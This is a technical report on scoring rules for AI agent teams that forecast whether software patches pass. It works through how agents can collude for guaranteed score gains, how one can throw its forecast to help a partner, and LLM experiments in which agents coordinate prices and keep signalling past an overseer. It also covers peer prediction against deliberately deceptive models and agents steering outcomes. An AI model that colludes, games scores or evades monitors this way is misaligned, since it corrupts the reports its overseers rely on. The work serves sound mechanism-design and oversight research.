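For a smooth score on a yes/no event, the coalition can raise its total score whether the patch passes or fails. Each possible report earns one score if the patch passes and another if it fails. The coalition picks a common report for which the difference between these two scores equals the average difference for the honest reports. Switching to it changes the total by the same amount in both outcomes. That amount must be positive, because an agent that believed the common report would expect any other report to score worse.

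Under the Brier score, this common report is the ordinary mean of the agents' beliefs. Under the logarithmic score, it is the probability whose log-odds are the average of the agents' log-odds. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 have odds of 1 and 9, so the common odds are 3 and the common report is 0.75. The pair's total score rises by ln 1.25, or about 0.22, whether or not the event happens.

Scoring agents relative to each other doesn't stop them from gaining by collusion. Chun and Shachter found arbitrage in competitive scores, which compare each agent with the rest, and in market scoring rules. Suppose four agents each earn their Brier score minus the average score of the other three. The tester and the reviewer still gain a combined 0.053 by agreeing on 0.7, and the other two agents lose that amount between them. In a logarithmic market, if one colluder trades before an outsider and the other trades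 after, the two still collect the sum of their logarithmic scores, minus an amount they don't control as long as the outsider's price stays the same.

### What the coordinator loses

If two agents whose honest reports would be 0.5 and 0.9 both report 0.7, the coordinator doesn't learn that they disagreed, which might have been a good reason to look at the patch again. The plain average is still 0.7, but other ways of combining the reports give different answers. If half of all patches pass and the two agents have independent evidence, adding log-odds gives 0.90 for the honest reports and 0.84 for the coordinated ones.

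The coordinator also can't tell which agent knew more. After a hundred such patches, the tester and the reviewer have identical scores, so the coordinator can't learn whom to trust, and it can't correct each agent's calibration separately.

The coordinator can't rely on the average either, because the coalition can choose its common report from a range. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example with beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, where any common report from 0.546 to 0.637 guarantees a profit. For the tester and the reviewer, the range is about 0.64 to 0.73. If the coordinator ships only patches whose average report is above 0.7, the pair can report 0.72, get the patch shipped and still gain at least 0.02 points.

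*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) points out that forecasters often discuss questions in small groups before they report. This can improve the forecasts, but it also gives the group a chance to collude. The paper adds that a hidden intermediary could collect honest reports, pass on only an average and keep the difference. In a team of AI agents, a program between the agents and the coordinator could do the same.

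### Payments that allow no certain gain

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper payment could prevent arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues came close with two designs. In the first, the payments depend on the sum *S* of all *n* reports:

$$\Big(S-\frac n2\Big)^k+k\,(y-r_i)\Big(S-\frac n2\Big)^{k-1},$$

where *k* is an even number. An agent acting alone does best by reporting its belief. A coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its members' reports, so replacing 0.5 and 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.7 changes nothing. If *k* is large enough, raising the sum always lowers the coalition's payment when the patch fails, and lowering the sum always costs it when the patch passes.

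This works only if all reports stay between some ε and 1 − ε and *k* is greater than (*n* + 2)/(2ε). For four agents with reports limited to between 0.1 and 0.9, the smallest suitable *k* is 32. The first term of the payment is then about 3.4 million when everyone reports 0.9, but about 2 × 10⁻¹³ when the reports average 0.6. Dividing all payments by a constant keeps the incentives in theory but leaves almost nothing at stake on ordinary patches. The payments also can't be used to tell which agent was accurate, because if the reports average more than 0.5 and the patch passes, the agent that gave the lowest probability earns the most.

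Their second design has no limits on reports and no huge payments, but it only weakly rewards honesty. Each agent gets one point if its report is on the correct side of 0.5, plus a small fraction of the Brier score of the group's *median* report. Suppose five agents believe 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. If the others report honestly, the agent that believes 0.9 gets the same payment for any report from 0.6 to 1, because the median stays at 0.6. The honest report is still the only one that never does worse than another and sometimes does better, so an agent that doesn't know the other reports has some reason to be honest. A developer who needs precise probabilities from every agent would want a stronger incentive.

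The small fraction matters because agents can gain by coordinating their reports when the median's Brier score counts in full. Freeman and colleagues give an example with three agents who believe the event's probability is 1, 1 and 0. If all three report 0.5 instead, their total score rises from 1 to 2.25 if the event doesn't happen and from 5 to 5.25 if it does.

Neyman and Roughgarden settled the open question by constructing payments that are strictly proper, allow no arbitrage and place no limits on reports. For *m* agents, the main part of the payment is

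$$\text{own Brier score}-(m-1)^2\times\text{Brier score of the others' average report}.$$

A small added term, which also depends only on the other agents' reports, covers cases in which some agents report exactly 0 or 1. Since an agent's own report affects only its own score, an agent acting alone still does best by reporting honestly.

To see why a coalition can't profit for certain, write *x* for the gap between an agent's report and the outcome, and *X* for the sum of all the gaps. Multiplying by (*m* − 1)² turns the squared gap of the others' average into the square of their summed gaps. Apart from a constant, the agent's payment is therefore

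$$(X-x_i)^2-x_i^2=X^2-2Xx_i.$$

A coalition's total payment depends on its members' reports only through their sum. Suppose the tester and the reviewer form a coalition, and the other two agents report 0.4 and 0.6. The coalition gets −12.80 if the patch passes and −11.20 if it fails, whether its members report 0.5 and 0.9 or both report 0.7. (The developer can add a constant to make the payments positive.) Changing the sum lowers the coalition's total in one of the two outcomes.

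### The price of ruling out arbitrage

The others' average counts nine times as much as the agent's own score in a team of four, and 81 times as much in a team of ten. Most of the variation in an agent's payment therefore comes from the other agents' accuracy, which makes the payments a noisy training signal.

It also gives each agent a reason to make its colleagues less accurate. If the tester hides a failing log and the score of the others' average drops by 0.1, the tester's payment rises by 0.9. The proof of honesty doesn't cover this, because it treats the other reports as fixed.

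The most serious weakness is that the agents can still collude in a way that every member, by its own belief, expects to benefit the coalition, though the gain isn't certain. Neyman and Roughgarden call this *expected arbitrage*. In their example, all the agents believe the probability is 0.5, but all report certainty in the same outcome. With four agents and the formula above, each expects −6 from honesty and −4 from the joint lie. Under an ordinary Brier score, agents with the same belief can't raise their expected total by misreporting together.

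The problem is worse for copies of one model. If all four agents always give the same report, each one's payment is its Brier score minus nine times that score, or −8 times the score, so they earn the most by being as wrong as possible. A developer who trained one model to play all four roles and rewarded it with the total payment would be training it to give bad forecasts. Since training normally maximises expected reward, the ordinary Brier score is safer for such a team, even though it allows arbitrage.

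*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents two mechanisms that are also meant to close this gap. They are strictly proper and don't allow expected arbitrage, even when the agents can see each other's predictions.

A simpler option for a developer who controls the whole team is to have each agent report before it sees the others' reports and earn only its own score. As long as the agents have no other channel, they can't learn each other's beliefs or share the gain, both of which a coalition needs to do.

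### A partner that loses on purpose

A coalition can also gain through stakes. Under WALLA, an agent earns points by beating a baseline set by the other agents' forecasts, so a partner can help by forecasting badly. The figures below were calculated for this report from Luo and colleagues' payoff rule and are not results from their experiments.

Take WALLA I with only two agents and a stake cost *c* of 0.5. Both believe a patch has a 0.7 chance of passing. If both are honest, neither expects an advantage, so neither stakes or earns anything. Now suppose one of them agrees to be the loser:

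1. The loser reports 0 and stakes 0.001. Its expected Brier score is 0.30. As the only other agent, it determines the whole baseline, however small its stake is.
2. The winner reports 0.7 honestly and expects a score of 0.79, an advantage of 0.49.
3. The winner's best stake is 0.49/(2 × 0.5) = 0.49.
4. Its expected payoff is 0.49 × 0.49 − 0.5 × 0.49², or about 0.12.
5. The loser expects to lose only about 0.0005.

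The winner gains 0.326 if the patch passes and loses 0.360 if it fails. The expected gain is therefore 0.7 × 0.326 − 0.3 × 0.360, or about 0.12, which confirms the result. This isn't arbitrage, because the pair gains on average but can lose on any one patch.

In general, a pair that believes the likelier outcome has probability *p* expects to gain about *p*⁴/(4*c*). At *c* = 0.5, that is 0.03 when *p* is 0.5, 0.33 when *p* is 0.9, and 0.5 when the pair is certain. The pair therefore expects to gain most on the patches that are easiest to predict, which are the ones the coordinator least needs forecasts for.

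A coalition of three can also increase the guaranteed gain that WALLA I offers when other agents disagree. If two partners place equal, tiny stakes on reports of 0 and 1, the third can report 0.5, stake 0.25 and earn the coalition about 0.03 per question whatever the outcome. WALLA II removes the guaranteed gain, but it is the same as WALLA I when there are only two agents, so a partner can still lose on purpose.

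Honest outsiders reduce the gain because their scores also count towards the baseline. The loser then has to stake more to lower the baseline, and it loses more. The table assumes that the outsiders also believe and report 0.7, that their stakes don't change, and that the pair chooses its stakes to maximise its expected total.

| Outsiders' total stake | Loser's best stake | Pair's expected gain |
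|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close to 0 | 0.120 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.036 |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 0.058 or more | None | 0 |

WALLA II is more robust here. With outside stakes of 0.01, the pair's gain falls to about 0.034, compared with 0.058 under WALLA I. But neither version guarantees that outsiders will provide this protection, because honest agents that expect no advantage stake nothing.

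A two-agent coalition can take at most 1/(4*c*) per question, the subsidy limit described earlier, and a pair that is sure of the outcome takes the full amount. Doubling *c* would halve the pair's gain, but it would also halve honest agents' stakes.

Another remedy is to use a baseline that no agent controls, such as the score of the base rate. Luo and colleagues' proof of honest reporting still holds with such a baseline, and a deliberately bad forecast would help nobody. But every agent could earn up to 1/(4*c*) at once, so the possible subsidy would grow with the size of the team. Two agents with equal stakes could also still gain by averaging their reports.

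### Do language models collude?

Theory shows what a coalition could gain, but agents must still find the opportunity and take it. Two experiments, one in a market and one in cooperative work, tested whether language models coordinate against others.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers trade metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. GPT-4.1 played all ten agents in the main experiments. In ten sessions, the sellers could send each other one message per round, and in ten others they couldn't. The prompt didn't suggest using the messages to collude.

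When the sellers could message each other, they asked for higher and more similar prices, and their reasoning showed more intent to coordinate, as judged by another model. In further sessions, the researchers added an overseer that punished collusive messages, a note in which the chief executive demanded healthy profit margins, or both.

| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit |
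|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 |

The effect of messages on the prices buyers paid is uncertain, since the intervals overlap. Coordination didn't clearly help the sellers. Their average profit was lower with messages, though the intervals are wide.

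Oversight reduced coordination and prices, but it stopped working once the sellers were under pressure to make a profit. Some sellers also kept trying to signal to each other after the overseer limited their messages to a few characters, so a developer can't assume that shorter messages end coordination.

The high prices under pressure are weaker evidence of collusion than they look, because the note threatened every seller with decommissioning if its margins weren't healthy. Five copies of a model that receive the same threat may all hold out for high prices without any agreement, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge.

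*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were supposed to cooperate, for example by dividing software tickets among themselves. It tested 19 models, each on ten random versions of the task. In one condition, all the agents shared a public channel. In another, two of them also had a private channel, but their instructions were otherwise the same. In a third, the prompt told those two to maximise their joint reward.

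The researchers measured talk and actions separately. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, while *coalition advantage* measured whether the pair came closer to the best results available to them than the other agents did.

| Change from the public channel alone | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models with any rise in coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
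| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Across models, the private channel alone raised the collusion rating by 0.51 points (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, but the interval (−0.52 to 1.19) includes zero. It rose in 11 of 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a private channel reliably leads to collusive talk, but that the agents don't reliably gain from their actions.

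Even "collusive talk" may be too strong a term for a half-point rise. In one private message, an agent says which task it will take and suggests avoiding duplicates, which would be sensible in any team. On the rating scale, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. The researchers also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

The one tentative exception is GPT-4.1-mini. When Nakamura and colleagues tested it on 50 versions of the task, the private channel raised coalition advantage by 2.18 (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30). They treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for its large effect in the first experiment.

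In a simulated hospital, pairs of agents instructed to collude achieved their aims more reliably when one of them was in charge of shared supplies than when both were department agents. The coordinator in the example team has a similar position, so its messages and decisions deserve the closest monitoring. Nakamura and colleagues also found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against independent information both significantly reduced collusion.

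Coordination also happens outside such tests. Nakamura and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. They say these agents used message boards to pursue an objective other than the one they were given.

### Agreement or the same model?

Neither experiment scored agents on probabilities, so neither shows that language models collude when they are scored that way. A test for such collusion would have to rule out two other reasons agents might give similar reports.

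Copies of one model often give the same answer, as the previous section showed. They can do this without communicating, and it gains them no arbitrage because they have no disagreement to remove. An experimenter can measure how much the agents agree by giving them the same evidence and no way to communicate. Only agreement beyond that level could be a sign of coordination.

Agents that communicate may also converge because they have learned from each other. The direction in which their reports move can help distinguish this from collusion. Suppose half of all patches pass, and the tester and the reviewer, using independent evidence, estimate a patch's chance of passing at 0.7 and 0.8. If they share their evidence and update correctly, both should report about 0.90, higher than either initial estimate. If they are colluding for the guaranteed gain in Brier score, both report the average, 0.75.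 But a report of 0.75 doesn't prove collusion, since agents with overlapping evidence might reasonably settle there too.

The experimenter could then change only the reward. If the agents report their own beliefs when each earns its own score, but the average when they earn the total, the payoff is probably the cause. (When no outcome ever arrives and agents earn points for matching each other, agreement can pay even without a deal.)

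## Scoring questions that resolve late or never

Every score described so far needs an outcome. Hidden tests provide one within minutes, but a coordinator may care more about whether a patch causes a serious fault over the next year. Some questions never resolve, such as whether a rejected patch would have worked better than the one that shipped.

### Early results are a biased sample

Suppose 1,000 patches each have a 40% chance of causing a serious fault within a year, at a constant rate. A question about a patch resolves "yes" on the day a fault appears, but it can resolve "no" only when the year is over. About 42 questions have resolved after one month and about 225 after six months, all of them "yes". The "no" answers, about 600 of them, all arrive at the end of the year.

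Suppose the question is whether a patch will cause a serious fault within a year, and a developer scores only the forecasts that have resolved after a month. All the early answers are "yes", so an honest report of 0.4 gets a Brier score of 0.64 and a report of 1 gets a perfect score. Training on those scores would teach an agent to predict a fault in every patch. The direction of the bias depends on the wording. If the question is whether a patch will run for a year without a serious fault, all the early answers are "no", and a report of 0 does best.

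The bias can also persist in a team that has been running for years. If the team ships the same number of patches every month, 40% of the questions that resolve in a given month are "yes", which is the correct rate. But if the number of patches doubles every year, many "yes" answers come from the large recent batches, while all the "no" answers come from the smaller batches of a year ago. About half of the questions that resolve in a given month are then "yes", so a developer who used them to correct the agents' calibration would raise an accurate forecast from 0.4 to 0.5.

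Developers can avoid this bias by choosing which forecasts to score without looking at which have resolved. For example, a developer can ask whether a serious fault will appear within 30 days and score the forecast for every patch on day 30, including patches with no fault. Or the developer can wait a year and release the scores for all the patches shipped in January together. *ForecastBench* (2024) uses fixed dates for the questions it derives from datasets, with horizons from 7 days to 10 years. Its prediction market questions get a definitive score only when the market resolves them, so anyone who analyses them when only some have resolved should check for this bias.

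Fixed dates can also give the agent feedback sooner. On the day a patch ships, the agent could state, for each of the next twelve months, the probability that the patch will have a fault that month if it has had none before. In the example, each probability is about 4.2%. Each month, the developer then scores the forecast for every patch that had no fault before that month. With the logarithmic score, a patch's monthly scores add up to the score for a full forecast of the month in which its first fault appears, if any.

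### Distant questions get less effort

An agent may value a point in five years less than a point today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, it values the later point at 0.78 of a point today. Multiplying a strictly proper score by 0.78 doesn't change the best report, but it reduces how much work is worth putting into it. Suppose an hour of extra testing would improve the tester's expected Brier score by 0.05, and the tester would give up 0.045 points today to avoid that hour. The hour is worthwhile if the question resolves tomorrow. If it resolves in five years, the improvement is worth only 0.039 today, and the tester does better by skipping the work.

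Discounting leaves the best report unchanged only if the date the score is awarded doesn't depend on the outcome. In the one-year example, a fault brings that date forward, so "yes" outcomes count for more. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the best report rises only from 0.4 to 0.406. For an agent that values a point next year at half a point today, it rises to about 0.5. Awarding all the scores at the end of the year removes the incentive to overstate the probability.

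Staking worsens the neglect of late-resolving questions, because an agent can't use staked points elsewhere until the question resolves. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays 1 in five years with a probability of 0.9 is worth about 0.71 today. A trader who believes 0.9 would refuse to buy it at 0.75, so anyone who reads the price as a probability would get too low a number.

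Prices for unlikely events tend to be too high. Suppose an event two years away has a true probability of 0.05, and a safe investment would earn 8% over the two years. If the price is 0.07, a trader can bet against the event by paying 0.93 for an expected 0.95, a return of about 2%. Traders have little reason to correct the price, because the bet doesn't match the safe return until the price reaches about 0.12. If the price is too low, at 0.03, a trader can pay 0.03 for an expected 0.05, a return of 67%. Errors therefore last longer when they push the price toward 0.5.

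Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, now pay interest on open positions to counter this problem. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the idea in 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders running on GPT-5.2. Every trader started with $10,000 and saw 200 random draws from the true probability, which was 0.05 or 0.95. After ten rounds of trading, the traders could put their remaining cash into a safe asset earning 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. Traders in half the markets were told that the event would resolve in four days, and the rest were told two years.

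| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of traders' wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices (percentage points) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The longer horizon raised the error of the final price by 0.72 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. The traders' average belief also moved further from the price, which suggests that their beliefs were more accurate than the price but they chose not to trade on them. The effect of interest on accuracy is less certain than the 83% figure suggests, because the improvement wasn't statistically significant when Maresca averaged the errors over all ten rounds. Interest had a much larger and clearer effect on participation.

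A theoretical model that Maresca adapted to this setting predicted an error of about 6 percentage points, roughly eight times the measured effect, possibly because the simulated traders had equally good information at both horizons. Real traders usually know less about distant events. The simulation may also understate the problem. Maresca left out traders with a low tolerance for risk because they hardly took part in pilot runs, and each trader had only one market to bet in, whereas a team of agents could usually bet the same points on questions that resolve sooner.

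To keep agents from skipping questions that resolve late, a developer could credit interest on staked points or give each agent a separate budget for those questions. When agents only state probabilities, the developer can require an answer to every question, as *ForecastBench* does, but agents can still answer the slow ones carelessly.

### Does calibration on short questions carry over?

There seems to be no direct evidence that AI agents trained on 30-day questions make trustworthy one-year forecasts. Turtel and colleagues' training experiment used events at most 90 days away. ForecastBench could eventually compare the same models across time horizons, but none of its ten-year questions can resolve before 2034.

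The nearest evidence comes from human traders. Maresca cites a 2013 study in which Lionel Page and Robert Clemen analysed more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former prediction market. Prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before a market closed, but further ahead they were biased toward 0.5. In markets with more than 100 days left, prices of 0.2 and 0.8 were biased by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. This is discouraging, though some of the bias may reflect traders' reluctance to tie up money rather than poor judgement about distant events.

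Calibration on short-term questions might also not carry over to long-term ones, because long-term forecasts depend on how the rate of events changes over time. Suppose two agents both give a patch a 4.2% chance of a serious fault in the first month, and both are well calibrated on such questions. One assumes that the rate stays constant, which gives a 40% chance over a year. The other assumes that most faults show up early and that the rate halves every month, which gives about 8%. Asking more one-month questions about new patches can't show which agent is right. Questions about older patches would help, because they show how the rate changes.

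### Grading against a later forecast

If an outcome is hard but possible to observe, the developer can check a random sample of cases, as in the audits described earlier. If it is impossible to observe, the agent's score has to come from a *proxy*, something observable that stands in for the outcome.

A common proxy for the outcome is a later forecast *f*, which gives the agent's report *r* a score of 1 − (*r* − *f*)². The agent then scores best by reporting the value it expects for *f*. That value equals the agent's own belief if the later forecaster is honest, knows everything the agent knew and updates correctly. Such a forecaster may change its mind, but nobody can predict in which direction.

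An agent scored against a later forecaster has a reason to misreport if it can predict that forecaster's error. If the later forecasters were Kaddour and colleagues' overconfident GPT reviewers, the agent would score best by reporting about 0.73 for a typical patch, even if it knew that only 35% pass.

Even an honest, well-calibrated forecaster is a poor proxy for the outcome if it lacks the evidence of the agent being scored. Suppose a tester is scored against a reviewer's report. Half of all patches are good, and the two agents have independent evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. When the tester's evidence favours a patch, it believes the patch has a 0.8 probability of being good. But it expects the reviewer to report 0.8 only 68% of the time, when the reviewer's evidence also favours the patch, and 0.2 otherwise. The average of those reports is 0.61, so the tester gets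 its best expected score by reporting 0.61 instead of 0.8.

The problem shrinks if the later forecast uses more evidence. The figures below are calculated for the same example, with a later forecaster that never sees the tester's report.

| Independent pieces of evidence behind the later forecast | Best report for a tester that believes 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.78 |

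*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters in one group for coming close to the forecasts of another. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, summarises two studies of it with human forecasters. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper score or no scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than no scoring, and slightly less accurate ones than the proper score, though the latter difference wasn't statistically significant. People under reciprocal scoring also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under the proper score.

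The lack of a significant difference is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the two methods are equally good. The second study used questions whose outcomes nobody could observe, so it demonstrated the method without testing its accuracy. Neither study used AI agents, which may share more of their errors than people do.

### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that uses its own final forecast in place of the outcome:

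1. Agents arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and states a probability.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small probability α.
3. The last *k* agents receive a flat fee.
4. Every earlier agent earns points for moving the market's probability closer to the final agent's.

If an agent moves the probability from *q* to *q*′, and the final agent reports *r*, the payment is

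$$r\ln\frac{q'}{q}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q'}{1-q}.$$

This is the logarithmic market rule averaged over the two outcomes, with *r* as the chance of "yes". An agent that moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 0.33 if the final report *r* is 0.9 and loses 0.50 if it is 0.3.

The gap of *k* agents is there to stop an agent from misleading the agent that determines its score. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the first agent's evidence can lead it to a probability of either 0.49 or 0.99, and the only agent after it knows almost nothing. Suppose the first agent believes 0.49. If it reports 0.49, the second agent reports something close to that, and the first agent's score (before subtracting the score of the starting probability) is −0.693. If it reports 0.99 instead, the second agent believes it and also reports about 0.99. This raises the first agent's score to −0.055, because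 the logarithmic rule gives a higher score when two agents agree on a near-certainty than when they agree on a probability near 0.5.

If enough independent evidence arrives between the two agents, it outweighs the false report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, for a large enough *k*, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each agent does best by being honest if it expects the others to be. Random stopping helps because no agent knows whether it will be among the last *k*. To get an average of *T* scored agents, the designer sets α to 1/(*T* + *k*). With *T* = 20 and *k* = 6, each agent has about a 79% chance that its payment will depend on its report.

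The number of later reports, *k*, that guarantees honesty depends heavily on the agents' evidence. If every agent's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, the formula shows that 6 later reports are enough. If every agent has evidence like that in the 0.49-or-0.99 example, the formula gives about 1,250. Fewer might be enough in practice, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not necessarily the smallest. The example team of four agents is too small in either case.

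The proof also rests on five assumptions:

- All agents are rational and indifferent to risk, and they all know this about each other.
- They start from the same prior probabilities, and this too is common knowledge.
- Different evidence always leads to different probabilities, so agents can infer each other's evidence from the reports.
- The agents' evidence is independent, given the outcome.
- Every agent has at least some minimum amount of information, and no piece of evidence is close to conclusive.

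Independence is the least plausible assumption for a team of AI agents, since copies of one model tend to make the same errors. An agent that avoids a shared mistake can then lose points for disagreeing, as in a WOMAC contest. The developer could put trusted agents from other model families at the end of the market, which Srinivasan and colleagues' design allows.

Uninformative reporting can also be an equilibrium. Suppose the market starts at 0.5 and every agent always reports 0.9, whatever its evidence. The first agent gains 0.37 for moving the probability, and later agents gain nothing because they don't change it. But an agent that reports something else loses points, since the final report will still be 0.9. Agents score higher on average with honest reporting, so they have some reason to prefer it, but nothing forces them to abandon the uninformative pattern once they are in it.

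A variant that pays agents sooner can have a worse equilibrium. If each agent is scored against the agent an even number of steps later, agents can alternate between reporting 0 and 1. Each report then matches the one it is scored against and is the opposite of the one before it, which earns an infinite payment under the logarithmic rule. Scoring every agent against the same final agent prevents this. Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments with their market to future work.

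### Paying agents for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets are closely related to *peer prediction*, a group of methods that reward agents for how well their reports predict other agents' reports. The name comes from a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. Honest agents are all responding to the same patch, so each agent's report helps predict the others.

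The simplest version gives two reviewers a point each whenever their verdicts match. Suppose half of all patches are good and each reviewer independently judges 80% of patches correctly. Honest reviewers match 68% of the time, but reviewers that both say "good" every time without reading anything always match. They don't need to agree on this beforehand, because a reviewer that expects the other to say "good" scores best by saying it too.

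Better versions remove the reward for constant answers by scoring reviewers on many patches at once. One version splits the patches into two halves and counts how often two reviewers give each pair of verdicts in each half. If *a* is the share of patches in a half that both call good, *d* is the share both call bad, and *b* and *c* are the shares for the two kinds of disagreement, the determinant for that half is *ad* − *bc*. The method then multiplies the two determinants.

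| What the two reviewers do | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Say "good" if the patch is shorter than average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Constant answers now earn nothing, but the last row, where half of all patches are shorter than average, shows a remaining weakness. If both reviewers judge patches by length instead of quality, they agree perfectly and earn more than honest reviewers do. Proofs that honesty is best usually don't cover shared clues such as length, because they assume that an agent has only its own judgement to report. A reviewer that always swaps "good" and "bad" earns the same as an honest one, because the swap changes the sign of both determinants and leaves their product the same.

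*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this determinant payment to language models. One model generates answers, and several others, built on different base models, judge whether each answer is right. The judges earn the determinant payment, and the generator earns a point when the judges' majority verdict matches the kind of answer it was trying to give, right or wrong. An algorithm then adjusts the probabilities with which the models choose their answers and verdicts, without retraining the models.

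Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods on benchmarks including ARC, MMLU and GPQA. They also report that models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat models with 65 billion. Their method keeps each model close to a starting policy that they assume is truthful. This makes the judges unlikely to swap "good" and "bad", but it also means the reward isn't the only thing keeping them honest.

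### Weak models checking strong ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to written answers, using models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Their method needs at least two participants and a separate model called the expert, which they assume to be honest but which can be weak. To score one participant's answer, the expert predicts another participant's answer twice, first without and then with the first answer as a reference:

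$$\text{score}=\ln(\text{probability with the reference})-\ln(\text{probability without it}).$$

If reading the first answer doubles the probability that the expert gives to the second, the first participant scores ln 2, or about 0.69. An answer that is the same for every question scores about zero. Everyone giving such answers is still an equilibrium, but Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives a higher score than honesty if all the models share the same prior beliefs. If their priors differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts.

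The training experiment started by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. The model was then trained to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers and an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a model to judge the answers directly, even a judge with 7 billion parameters. The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment shows that the method can undo deception, but not that it can make a normal model more accurate.

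Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores can identify participants told to deceive. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction generally worked better as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. Their explanation is that a misleading reference does more damage to the predictions of a weak expert, which has to rely on it, than to those of a capable expert, which can work out the answer alone and gains little from a reference. The misleading reference therefore gets a lower score when the expert is weak.

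The pattern varied, however, across 36 pairings of experts and participants. An honest model outscored its deceptive twin on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing, where guessing would give 50%. The best result came from a 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, which is the opposite of a weak expert checking strong models.

The scores also say little about whether a particular answer is right:

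| Expert's size (parameters) | Correlation of peer-prediction score with correctness | Same for direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes/no outcome. That can lower a correlation somewhat, but it can't make a positive one negative. Averaging over whole subjects gave a correlation of 0.50 overall, about 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer could use such scores to compare models in technical subjects, after checking them on questions with known answers, but the scores wouldn't give the coordinator a probability for a particular patch.

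The initial results on collusion depend on the expert. With four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when half the participants were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three of the four were.

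The deceptive copies in these tests had separate instructions and didn't communicate, so the results show what happens when deceivers are common, but not when they conspire. Agents that planned consistent lies together might do better, and the proofs don't rule this out because they cover only one agent deviating alone.

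## When agents can change the outcome or the scorer

Scoring against a real outcome doesn't guarantee honest reports if the agent can change that outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that an early paper on the theory of proper scores, by John McCarthy in 1956, explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event.

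### Why a proper score rewards predictable outcomes

If an event has probability *p*, an agent that honestly reports *p* has an expected Brier score of 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.75 when *p* is 0.5 and rises toward 1 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. An agent that can move the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, and honestly reports 0.95, raises its expected score from 0.75 to about 0.95. Moving the probability down to 0.05 raises the score by the same amount. Other strictly proper scores have the same defect, because the honest expected score is a strictly convex function of *p* and rises as *p* moves away from the function's lowest point.

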